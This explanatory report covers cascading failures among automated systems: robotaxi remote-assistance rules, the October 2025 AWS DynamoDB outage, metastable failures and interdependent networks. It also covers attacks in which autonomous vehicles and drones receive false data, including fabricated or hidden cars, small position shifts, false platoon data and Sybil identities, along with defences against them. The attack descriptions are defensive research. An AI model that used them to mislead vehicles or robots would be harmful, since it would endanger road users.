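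Two newer UN instruments, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, cover automated driving more widely, including vehicles with no driver. These June 2026 rules compare a vehicle with a competent human driver. Such a driver does not stop at a junction because a phone has lost its signal, so a strict regulator could refuse to approve a car that stops there when it loses its connection. The accompanying guidance, which is not binding, also lists stopping in the lane as a possible outcome. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide made with the help of language models, the text of that guidance was still changing in November 2026. Seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, have proposed further amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

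In the summer of 2026, China issued its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Chi, 2026) reports that the standard regulates when a vehicle must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre and how the vehicle carries it out. According to TechNode, the standard also covers remote assistance.

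Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, are more specific. According to the same guide, a vehicle in trouble must respond in a way that minimises risk, and the company must send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. The company must normally have one remote safety officer for each vehicle, or one for every three with special approval. A fleet of 1,500 cars would therefore need at least 500 officers, well above the 300 assistants required in the worst row of the table. This would largely prevent an overflow like the one in the example, but few companies could afford it for a large fleet. The 15-minute limit matters most when many cars stop together, but it is also harder to meet then, because 100 stopped cars need dozens of crews at once.

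Chongqing took another approach in a law that came into effect on 1 November 2026, which provides for safety officers to take over a vehicle remotely through a cloud platform. They could then clear a blocked junction if the connection works. But this also creates the remote control that Waymo and Aurora chose to leave out, which an intruder on the platform could use.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Markey report. Several companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles typically pull over when they cannot reach an assistant in time, but each company set its own limit on acceptable delay. Average one-way transmission times ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. These differences matter much less than the wait for a free assistant, which lasted minutes in San Francisco. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate,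 according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

California's motor vehicle department has long required driverless cars to have a communication link to a remote operator and to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Companies usually treat these figures as confidential, but Waymo voluntarily released its totals for the blackout. A state law, AB 1777, governs how driverless cars and first responders interact at emergencies, including through electronic boundaries that the cars must respect. To comply, the cars must first receive the boundary data. When a Waymo car blocked the street during the fire near Grant Avenue, the city had already sent two messages telling the companies to avoid the area.

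San Francisco wants rules that apply to the whole fleet. It has asked the state to make companies prepare emergency plans, discuss them with local agencies and test them in exercises. The requirements would increase as the fleet grows. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written about robotaxi regulation, also wants companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking should address.

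## How do interacting automated systems break each other?

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cautious cars and its remote assistants each did roughly what the company intended, but the combination blocked streets. Engineers can miss such problems because testing each part separately may reveal nothing wrong. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a much larger accidental failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS described it in enough detail to follow how several automated systems with sensible rules disabled one another.

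### An old plan overwrites a new one

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program looks up an address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The addresses belong to a large, changing set of load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, so AWS updates the directory automatically.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two programs divide this work. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers to use and each one's share of the traffic. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

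Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. It then works through a list of endpoints, the named addresses to which programs connect. Late on 19 October, events happened in an order that AWS had not foreseen:

1. One Enactor passed the check but then met unusually long delays at several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
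3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint in Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The fast Enactor had just started a routine clean-up of outdated plans. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the endpoint lost all its addresses.

Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which operation finishes first. The slow Enactor also acted on stale data, because its check was out of date by the time it replaced the plan.

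The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three copies of the Enactor from applying another plan. Programs could not connect to DynamoDB from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. They also had to repair some of their internal tools, which the outage had disabled.

### The cascade

The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., almost twelve hours after the repair. Much of that time was spent restoring EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers.

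A program manages EC2's physical servers by holding a *lease* on each one, a time-limited record that it renews every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual computers that were already running kept working, but the program could not start new ones on servers whose leases had expired.

When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to restore the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS gives no figures, but an example shows how this can go on forever. Suppose the manager can restore 100 leases a minute, an attempt expires after five minutes, and 2,000 servers need a lease at once. The manager restores 500 in the first five minutes. The other 1,500 attempts expire but stay in the queue, and 1,500 new ones join behind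 them. The manager spends the next 15 minutes on the expired attempts, by which time the new ones have expired too, so it never restores another lease despite running at full speed.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

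New virtual computers also need network settings, and a backlog of those settings had built up. Load balancers run *health checks*, which test whether equipment responds and take it out of service if it does not. The checks began testing new computers before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy equipment failed a check and left service, then passed the next check and returned. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response that took more healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36 a.m.

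Other automated responses also did harm because they assumed that the rest of AWS was working.

| Service | Intended response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda, which runs customers' programs | Shut down computers that fail health checks | EC2 could not reliably supply new ones, so parts of Lambda ran short |
| Redshift, a data warehouse | Replace computers whose credentials have expired | Databases stayed unusable while they waited for replacements, some until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October |
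| Customer support site | Bypass an account check if it fails to respond | The check responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers |

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them back on. It also said it would test lease recovery, limit EC2's incoming work based on queue length, and cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

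Fixing the race condition prevents one sequence of events. The cap on removing capacity is probably more valuable, because it works no matter why the checks fail. If most of the equipment really is broken, though, the cap makes the load balancer keep sending requests to some of it.

### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with two properties will have accidents however good their parts and operators are. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another with little slack, so a problem spreads before anyone can intervene.

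The Enactors were interactively complex. The clean-up and the delayed update were each harmless on their own, and AWS's engineers had apparently not considered how they might interact. Perrow also warned that safety devices add new interactions. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, which made a race between them possible.

Some parts of AWS were more tightly coupled to DynamoDB than others. A running virtual computer continued without it, but a server lease expired if the manager could not reach DynamoDB for long enough. Coupling is usually the easier property for a designer to change, for example by making leases last longer. But a longer lease means that the manager may rely on outdated information about a server.

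Opponents' systems can also become tightly coupled. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation between nuclear powers. They also expect that well-designed automation could give leaders more time to decide.

A common criticism of Perrow is that neither property is easy to measure. The theory explains why the AWS failure was possible, but AWS could not have used it to identify in advance which two programs to worry about.

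### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The lease manager stayed overloaded after DynamoDB had recovered. Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this pattern *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A temporary trigger pushes a busy system into overload, and the system's own reactions keep it there after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since fields such as control engineering and health care have long known of similar problems.

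*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that gets no answer within five seconds sends the request again, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server was still overloaded 30 minutes later when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

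The difference comes from the waiting time. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients time out and resend their requests. Five new requests a second can then become as many as 30, which keeps the queue full, and the server spends its time on requests that have already timed out. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear, which is within the clients' timeout, but the shorter queue rejects more requests during the surge.

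*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, drawn from hundreds of public incident reports. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers had to cut the load directly to recover from more than half. The reports were often vague, so the researchers sometimes had to use their judgement. The study shows that metastable failures cause some of the worst outages, but it cannot show how common they are because companies do not publish every incident.

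Companies accept the risk because spare capacity is expensive. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and serves 90% of requests, lets the company handle 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, looked for a cause that does not depend on overload. They defined a *metastable fault* as a loop of components in which each component's attempt to recover from a disturbance can disturb the next. They proved that, in their model, every metastable failure requires such a loop, but whether a loop leads to failure also depends on the order in which the components do their work. In their example of a retry storm, the server can avoid failure without extra capacity by answering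 new requests before repeated ones.

The definition covers failures that do not look like overload. At a large gaming platform, for example, the number of active servers kept rising and falling instead of settling. AWS's health checks may have been a similar case, as they repeatedly removed and restored the same equipment.

### When two networks depend on each other

A power station may need a computer network to control it, while the network needs the station's power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated how far damage spreads when two whole networks depend on each other this way.

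In this model, each network has many nodes, linked at random, with an average of k links per node. Every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to its own network's largest cluster. An accident removes all but a fraction p of the first network's nodes at random. The partners of the removed nodes then fail, which disconnects more nodes in the second network. Those nodes' partners in the first network fail in turn, and so on.

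Let S be the chance that a node which survived the accident is connected to its network's large cluster. For a single network,

S = 1 − e^(−kpS)

and the share of nodes still working is pS. With two interdependent networks, a node and its partner must both be connected, so S² replaces S on the right:

S = 1 − e^(−kpS²)

The working share is then pS². The table gives the solutions for very large networks with an average of four links per node.

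| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | Almost none |

A single network collapses only when p falls below 1/k, which here means losing 75% of its nodes. The pair collapses when p falls below about 2.46/k, a loss of just under 39%. It also collapses without much warning. Engineers who tested the pair with 38% of the nodes removed would find more than a third still working, but removing another 1% would stop nearly everything.

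Networks in which a few hubs have many links usually withstand random damage well. Buldyrev and colleagues found that they withstand it poorly when they depend on each other, partly because a hub in one network may depend on a node with few links in another. An attacker might therefore be able to disable a well-protected hub by attacking a weaker node it depends on.

In the model, links and partnerships are random, every node depends on a partner in the other network, nobody repairs anything, and a node outside the largest cluster always fails. A real power station that is cut off might still supply its own neighbourhood. A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks that depend on each other only in part, as they would if some computers had backup batteries. Neither version fits AWS well, because dozens of its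 services depended on one database. The model is more useful for showing that testing two networks separately can overstate their resilience than for predicting whether a particular pair will collapse.

### What an attacker gains

An attacker usually keeps a service overloaded by continuing to send it more traffic than it can handle. If the service is prone to metastable failure, the attacker can stop once the overload sustains itself.

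In the retry model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a server can process 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones, which leaves room for 5 more. Clients resend each unanswered request every four steps, so only 20 overdue requests are enough to use up the spare capacity. If the server normally received 20 new requests per step, it would take 60 overdue ones. A company that runs its servers closer to capacity saves money but makes this attack easier.

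Researchers have demonstrated several attacks that harm a system by triggering its correct reactions. The bus-off attack on cars, for example, triggers a safety feature that disconnects a healthy component. In *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks* (2003), Aleksandar Kuzmanovic and Edward Knightly attacked TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. A TCP sender treats heavy packet loss as a sign of congestion and waits, typically for at least a second, before trying again. An attacker can make it wait again by timing a short burst of traffic to coincide with each new attempt. If the attacker sends a 0.15-second burst every second, the connection may carry almost no data, even though the attacker is sending only 15% of the time.

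Cloud services that add computers when traffic rises have a similar weakness. Anat Bremler-Barr, Eli Brosh and Mor Sides (2017) demonstrated the Yo-Yo attack on Amazon EC2. The attacker sends a burst of traffic, waits for the service to add computers and then remove them, and sends another burst. Customers get slow service during each burst, and the victim pays for computers it does not need.

The clearest case outside a test is the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to US regulators, an investment company's program was selling futures contracts in proportion to recent trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster. A five-second pause in trading helped stop the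 fall. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. US authorities said his orders contributed to the crash, though how much is disputed.

AWS described the interaction between the Enactors that caused its failure as unlikely, but that is less reassuring if someone is trying to cause it. Suppose a delayed update does damage only if it arrives within a particular 50 milliseconds of each hour. A delay at a random moment then has a 1 in 72,000 chance of doing damage. An attacker who can see when the 50 milliseconds begin may need only one attempt. One who can't, but can cause a delay every minute, would succeed after about 50 days on average.

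An outsider would still have had great difficulty triggering this failure, because they would have needed to know about a flaw that AWS's own engineers had missed and to slow down a program inside AWS's network. An intruder with that access could probably do comparable damage more directly, though a well-timed delay might look like an accident. Huang and colleagues list no attack among the triggers in their study, but a company that reports only a "load spike" may not know or say who caused it.

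### Finding dangerous interactions in advance

Traditional safety methods mostly focus on how each part could fail, so they are of limited use when no part fails. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT and colleagues, is a method for identifying which commands could be dangerous, and when.

The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what and what information comes back. For each command, they look for *unsafe control actions*, which Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides into four kinds. Finally, they work out what could cause each one, such as a wrong measurement or a command that never arrives. The table applies the four kinds to the Enactor.

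| Unsafe control action | Example for the Enactor | In October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | No Enactor restores the empty address record | Happened |
| A command is unsafe in the circumstances | The clean-up deletes a plan that an endpoint is using | Happened |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An Enactor applies an old plan after a newer one | Happened |
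| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | An Enactor stops halfway, leaving endpoints on different plans | Not reported |

The *STPA Handbook* also warns that two controllers sharing a process without communicating may each make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing. That describes the slow and fast Enactors well. But such a table is easy to fill in after the event, and nobody knows whether analysts would have found this sequence beforehand.

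Better evidence comes from flaws that analysts found before any harm occurred. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes one in a Google system that copied road closures from an outside supplier to Google Maps. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent only the differences. If it failed to add a closure to the map, that closure would be in both the previous list and the next one, so the system would find no difference and never try again. Drivers would see the closed road as open, even though every component had worked as designed. The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, and Google fixed the flaw before it caused an incident.

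A USENIX article by Google engineers reports that STPA has found hundreds of such scenarios in Google's systems, typically after a few weeks of work per system. It also describes a major outage in 2021. A program that trims unused computing quotas received a wrong figure for how much a critical service was using and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks to give people time to object, but it did not notify anyone. Nobody knew to step in before the change took effect and caused the outage.

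The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with 59 of its staff. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports that they found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This was not an independent test, because Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. The staff pointed out that the quality of an analysis depends on the people who do it, and that the commission had no criteria for judging their competence.

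Other reports on STPA are also favourable. Slides by Kim cite a 2006 study of the US missile defence system, in which two people found so many flaws in three months that the military delayed deployment by six months to fix them. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, an older method that examines how each function could fail. These cases show that STPA finds hazards that other methods miss, but not what share of all hazards it finds, because the hazards that everyone missed were never recorded.

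There is less evidence for its security variant, STPA-Sec, which also considers how an attacker could cause an unsafe control action. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's trial did not cover cybersecurity. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for overlooking confidentiality and giving analysts too little guidance on security. For systems that lose data, the lack of guidance is probably more serious. An analyst who lists "the update arrives late" still has to work out whether anyone could delay it deliberately, and what resources that would take.

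STPA does not calculate how much load a system can withstand, so it cannot replace a numerical model. Isaacs and colleagues use a quick mathematical model to find settings that look dangerous, check those in a simulation, and run slow tests on real equipment only for the few that remain. In their example, the model's tipping point was about 40 requests queued and 30 waiting to be resent. They have simulated up to three dependent services so far, far fewer than the AWS failure involved.

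Both methods also require analysts to know how the systems work. A robotaxi company can examine its own cars and servers, but it cannot see how its cloud provider renews leases or deletes old plans. Before October 2025, AWS's customers had no reason to ask about these processes.

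## Can autonomous systems trust the data they share?

The programs that disabled one another at AWS all belonged to one company, and nobody had designed any of them to mislead the rest. Cars, drones and robots that exchange data often have different makers and owners, some of whom may have a reason to make their machines send false data.

Autonomous systems share data because each can sense only part of its surroundings. A car's LiDAR cannot detect a cyclist hidden behind a parked lorry, but a car on the other side can report the cyclist. In *collaborative perception*, vehicles combine their sensor data into one picture. Vehicles also exchange data to coordinate, for example to agree on the order in which they cross a junction or on a common speed for a *platoon*, a line of vehicles driving close together.

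### Valid signatures on false data

A message can carry a valid signature and still be false. A car's owner, or an intruder who controls the car, can falsify the data before the car signs it. Hamad and colleagues consider such insiders harder to stop than outsiders, because they have legitimate credentials. An authority can revoke those credentials, but only after somebody notices the false messages.

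The effects of false data can also spread through vehicles that send accurate messages. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and another 150 could change speed in response to messages. In one sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then accurately reported its new movement, which influenced another car. Checking the second message would not have exposed the attack, because that message was accurate.

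These runs cannot show how often such a chain would end in a crash, because Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's safe-speed check while a car was following commands based on messages.

### Competing collaborative systems

A participant can mislead others without being an attacker. Hamad and Steinhorst use the term *competing collaborative systems* for machines that exchange information for everyone's benefit while each pursues its own goals. One of their examples is an intersection where every driverless car tries to get through first.

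Suppose the cars agree that the first to arrive may cross first. Car A will arrive in 5 seconds and car B in 4.6. If A reports 4.5 seconds, B slows down and A's passengers avoid a short wait. A's maker may have chosen optimistic arrival estimates, without anyone hacking the car. Once other makers do the same, the reports no longer show which car will arrive first, and the rule stops working.

Removing self-interest altogether would not help. Hamad and colleagues point out that the cars could then get stuck at the intersection, each waiting for the others to go.

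A car can also gain an advantage without sending false data. Hamad and Steinhorst describe software that gets through a traffic jam faster by driving close to other vehicles and triggering their safety routines. This may be legal, though a human driver would consider it unethical. The researchers expect similar rivalry in factories, where machines from different suppliers may compete for the same job. These are predictions, and neither paper describes a case from real traffic.

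Secure communication does not solve this problem, so Hamad and Steinhorst also want data to be traceable and its senders accountable. With a record of past reports, a regulator could compare car A's predicted arrival times with its actual ones to detect the exaggeration. Hamad and colleagues call for strict national and international laws. Penalties would probably deter a company that runs a fleet for years, but not someone who tampers with one car for a single attack.

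### Own sensors or guidance from the road

According to Hamad and Steinhorst, the car industry disagrees about whether driverless cars should rely only on their own sensors or on guidance from infrastructure. A car that uses only its own sensors gives attackers fewer ways in. But it cannot see behind the lorry, and it optimises only its own journey, which encourages the pushy driving described above.

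An infrastructure-guided car receives data from roadside sensors. A camera above the intersection could detect the hidden cyclist and measure when each car will arrive, so car A would gain nothing by exaggerating. But one compromised camera could mislead every car nearby. Hamad and Steinhorst expect attacks on such infrastructure to be catastrophic and want it to have the highest level of security. Even with that security, they want vehicles to treat outside information as potentially malicious until proven otherwise.

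The rule that unverified messages may make a car drive more cautiously, but never less, is a sensible compromise here too, provided that the car can drive safely on its own sensors.

### Adding and hiding cars

Vehicles can share raw LiDAR points, a neural network's intermediate results (*feature maps*) or a finished list of detected objects. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) simulated attacks on all three. They used 300 scenarios for adding a false car and 300 for hiding a real one. Each scenario had three to five vehicles sharing data, one of which was the attacker.

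The attacker has little time, because a LiDAR typically produces a new scan every 100 milliseconds. The researchers' software therefore prepared false data from one scan and adjusted it to fit the next.

| Shared data | False car added | Real car hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86% | 87% |
| Feature maps | 90% | 99% |
| List of objects | 99% | 0.3% |

Attempts to hide a car from a shared list almost never worked, because one honest vehicle reporting the car was enough to keep it on the list. Sharing finished lists loses detail, but it makes this more dangerous attack much harder.

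The researchers also recorded data from three real cars at a test site and used it to recreate driving situations for Baidu's Apollo driving software. During a right turn, the attack made a false car appear in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped for it. In another scenario, the attack hid an approaching vehicle while a car was pulling out of a parking place. The vehicle reappeared in the last five frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision.

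### Plausibility checks

A *plausibility check* tests whether received data is physically possible and consistent with other sources. It is a basic tool of *misbehaviour detection*, the search for participants who send false data with valid credentials.

Some checks need only the messages themselves. If a car reports a speed of 20 metres per second but its reported position changes by 60 metres in one second, at least one of the reports is wrong. The table shows how such checks apply to five kinds of false message described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026).

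| False message from a moving car | Does it fit physics? | What a second view could show |
|---|---|---|
| The same position every time | No, the car reports a speed but never moves | The car is elsewhere |
| A new random position every time | No, the car jumps | The car is elsewhere |
| A random speed every time | No, speed and position disagree | The car moves steadily |
| The true position plus a fixed offset | Yes | The reported place is empty |
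| Correct data sent late | Yes, unless a reliable timestamp shows its age | The car has moved on |

A careful attacker will send physically plausible data, so the receiver needs a second view to detect it. In a defence built by Zhang and colleagues, each vehicle labels the road around it as free, occupied or unknown and shares this map, which is only about 10 kilobytes. The receiver merges the maps, giving priority to its own, and compares the result with the cars detected from the vehicles' combined data. A car detected in space marked free may be false, and space marked occupied where no car was detected may contain a hidden one.

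The paper reports a detection rate of 91.5%, with 3% false alarms, although its breakdown by type of attack shows rates of 81% to 84%. The check cannot work where no honest vehicle can see the place being checked. That was rare in the simulated scenarios, where honest vehicles could together see 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim. It would be more common on a country road with only two connected cars. If one of them is the attacker, the other has no second view of the space behind the lorry, where it most needs one.

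Honest vehicles also make mistakes. *IPEK* (2026), a proposed scheme for deciding which vehicles to trust, assumes that honest vehicles misjudge events more often the farther away they are. A check that flagged every disagreement would flag many honest vehicles, so designers ignore small disagreements.

### Small shifts that pass the checks

Attackers can exploit that tolerance. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that shifted the apparent position of a real car by up to half a metre, without adding or hiding any cars. The shift was small enough that the false position still overlapped most of the space the car really occupied.

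A false shift of half a metre matters because driving software predicts where other cars will go. If a car in the next lane seems to move half a metre sideways in 0.3 seconds, at that rate it would cross a lane in about two seconds. The victim may then brake to avoid a lane change that isn't happening. An attacker can also shift the apparent position of a stopped car that partly blocks the lane, so that the lane looks clear.

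The researchers tested both versions in a simulator where the victim's car reacted to what it perceived. The first caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 runs and cut the car's speed by about half on average. The second delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst of these, the car was 0.1 seconds from a collision and could no longer stop safely.

The attack was less effective on recordings from real vehicles. The researchers counted a case as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within three metres. This happened in 19% to 50% of cases based on simulated data but only 7% to 11% of those based on real recordings. They had also selected cases in which the two cars were already within ten metres of each other.

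Existing defences, including the shared maps, caught at most about 13% of these attacks. Some compare whole feature maps, and the shifted car occupies less than 0.3% of the area. Zhang and colleagues' new defence examines only objects that could affect the car's path. If the shared data and the car's own sensors disagree about such an object, the defence compares what each vehicle sent about that small area. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated data and about half of those on real recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At ten checks a second, each object that reaches the final comparison would trigger a false alarm every two seconds, so a car could not brake at every alarm.

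The defence works mainly because the attacker has to amplify its data to outweigh the data from honest vehicles, which report the shifted car in its true place. In single-frame tests without this amplification, the defence caught only 9% to 15% of attacks, but the attacks also succeeded less often.

A car could ignore shared data about objects that its own sensors detect well. But Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has found a reliable way to do this without losing information about hidden objects.

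### False data in a platoon

Vehicles in a platoon can drive closer together if they exchange their positions and speeds, but this leaves them less time to correct a mistake. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine cars in a single lane with a desired speed of 36 km/h. Each car calculated a safe acceleration for each of up to three cars ahead and used the lowest.

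Ten seconds into one run, the researchers began sending the fifth car false data that placed the three cars ahead 80 metres farther away than they were. The fifth car sped up and hit the fourth at 63 seconds. Choosing the most cautious of three answers did not prevent the crash, because all three depended on the false data.

In another run, the fifth car received false data showing the cars ahead moving at a tenth of their true speeds. It slowed down, and the car behind it reached the 600-metre mark 3.9 seconds late, but no cars crashed. This supports the rule of using shared data only to be more careful, at least in a single lane where following cars also slow down in time.

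Silwal and colleagues studied a worst case in which the attacker controls both the car's sensors and its communications. A car with a working radar might have detected the fourth car getting closer.

*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) describes a simulation in which collision avoidance still worked and false acceleration data did not cause a crash, but the attacker could control the distance between two vehicles. When the researchers added attack detection, it took a few seconds to detect the false data. The vehicle then stopped using the communicated data, and the platoon moved the compromised car to the rear, where no other car followed it.

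Other designs try to keep the platoon running during an attack. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) proposes running several controllers at once, each using different sensors. Normally they give the same command, so a disagreement reveals false data and the car can switch to an unaffected controller. This requires at least one controller that the attacker cannot reach. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, instead estimate the false part of a signal and compensate for it. They prove that the platoon's errors stay bounded however large the false signal becomes, as long as its rate of change is limited. The proof does not cover a sudden jump, which a plausibility check would be more likely to catch.

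### Resilient consensus

When vehicles need to agree on a single number, such as a speed, they can repeatedly average their own value with their neighbours'. With plain averaging, one participant that never changes its value can pull all the others to it. *Resilient consensus* prevents this by discarding extreme values first. The version in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) assumes that at most F participants are faulty or malicious. At each step, every honest participant does the following:

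1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its neighbours report 19, 20, 21 and 60, and F is 1. The plain average of all five values is 28. The resilient method discards 60 and 19 and averages 20, 20 and 21, which gives about 20.3. It discards one valid report, but it works without identifying which neighbour sent the false value or whether the 60 came from an attack or a broken sensor.

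LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an honest participant's new value always lies between the lowest and highest current values of the honest participants. The proof depends on F being large enough, because if more than F neighbours report values that are too high, the participant keeps at least one of those reports. Attackers can still influence which value within the honest range the group settles on.

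Staying within that range does not guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example where F is 2 and eight participants form two groups of four. Each participant is connected to the rest of its own group and to two members of the other. If one group starts at 20 and the other at 30, each participant discards both values from the other group as extreme, so no participant ever changes its value, even though none is lying. This network is well connected by the usual measure, because splitting it would require removing at least five participants.

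They therefore introduced a stricter measure, called *robustness*. Take any two separate groups of participants, and in each one count the members who receive values from at least F + 1 participants outside their own group. The network is robust enough if, for every such pair of groups, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the count includes every member of one of the groups
- the two counts add up to at least F + 1

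A member with F + 1 outside sources can discard F values that are too high or too low and still have one outside value left. If there are F + 1 such members, at least one is honest and can start to close the gap between the groups. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that when at most F participants in a fixed network misbehave, and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, the honest ones are guaranteed to agree only if the network meets this condition.

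A platoon fails the test even for F = 1 if each car receives data only from the cars directly in front of and behind it. When such a platoon is split into front and rear halves of at least two cars each, no car receives data from more than one car in the other half.

Checking the condition is also difficult. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently for every large network. The connections between moving vehicles may change before a check finishes. An attacker may also send false values only to the victim, and the proof for identical values then does not apply. LeBlanc and colleagues give separate conditions for such attackers.

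### Colluding attackers and invented identities

Resilient consensus fails if there are more than F attackers. If a second attacker in the example also reports 60, a car with F = 1 discards only one of the two false values and averages 20, 20, 21 and 60, which gives about 30. Setting F to 2 brings the result back to 20.3, but a third attacker would skew the average again, and each increase in F requires a more robust network.

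In a *Sybil attack*, a single attacker can do the same by sending messages under several names. The invented participants also make the network look better connected than it is. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) warns that defenders may then think the network meets the condition for resilient consensus when the real robots alone would not.

An authority that issues one identity to each robot can prevent this. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) relies on such an authority and describes this as reasonable for a group whose members do not change. Such an authority is harder to set up if unknown robots can join at any time.

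Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, tested defences that need no authority. They simulated teams of drones, usually eight, exploring buildings, forests and caves. Each drone announced where it was going and shared its map so that the others could search elsewhere. One compromised drone invented teammates that claimed unexplored areas and reported false walls. With eight invented teammates and no defence, the real drones left 45% of office space unexplored, but only 8% of forest space, where there were more ways into each area. No drone crashed and no message was lost, but the team finished early with an incomplete map.

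Resilient consensus cannot easily protect a map because a map is much more complex than a single number. But each drone can compare parts of the map with its own observations. With four fake teammates present, this check restored exploration to at least 99.4%. The more careful attackers still left 3,000 to 4,800 false cells in each honest drone's map, compared with about 60 without an attack.

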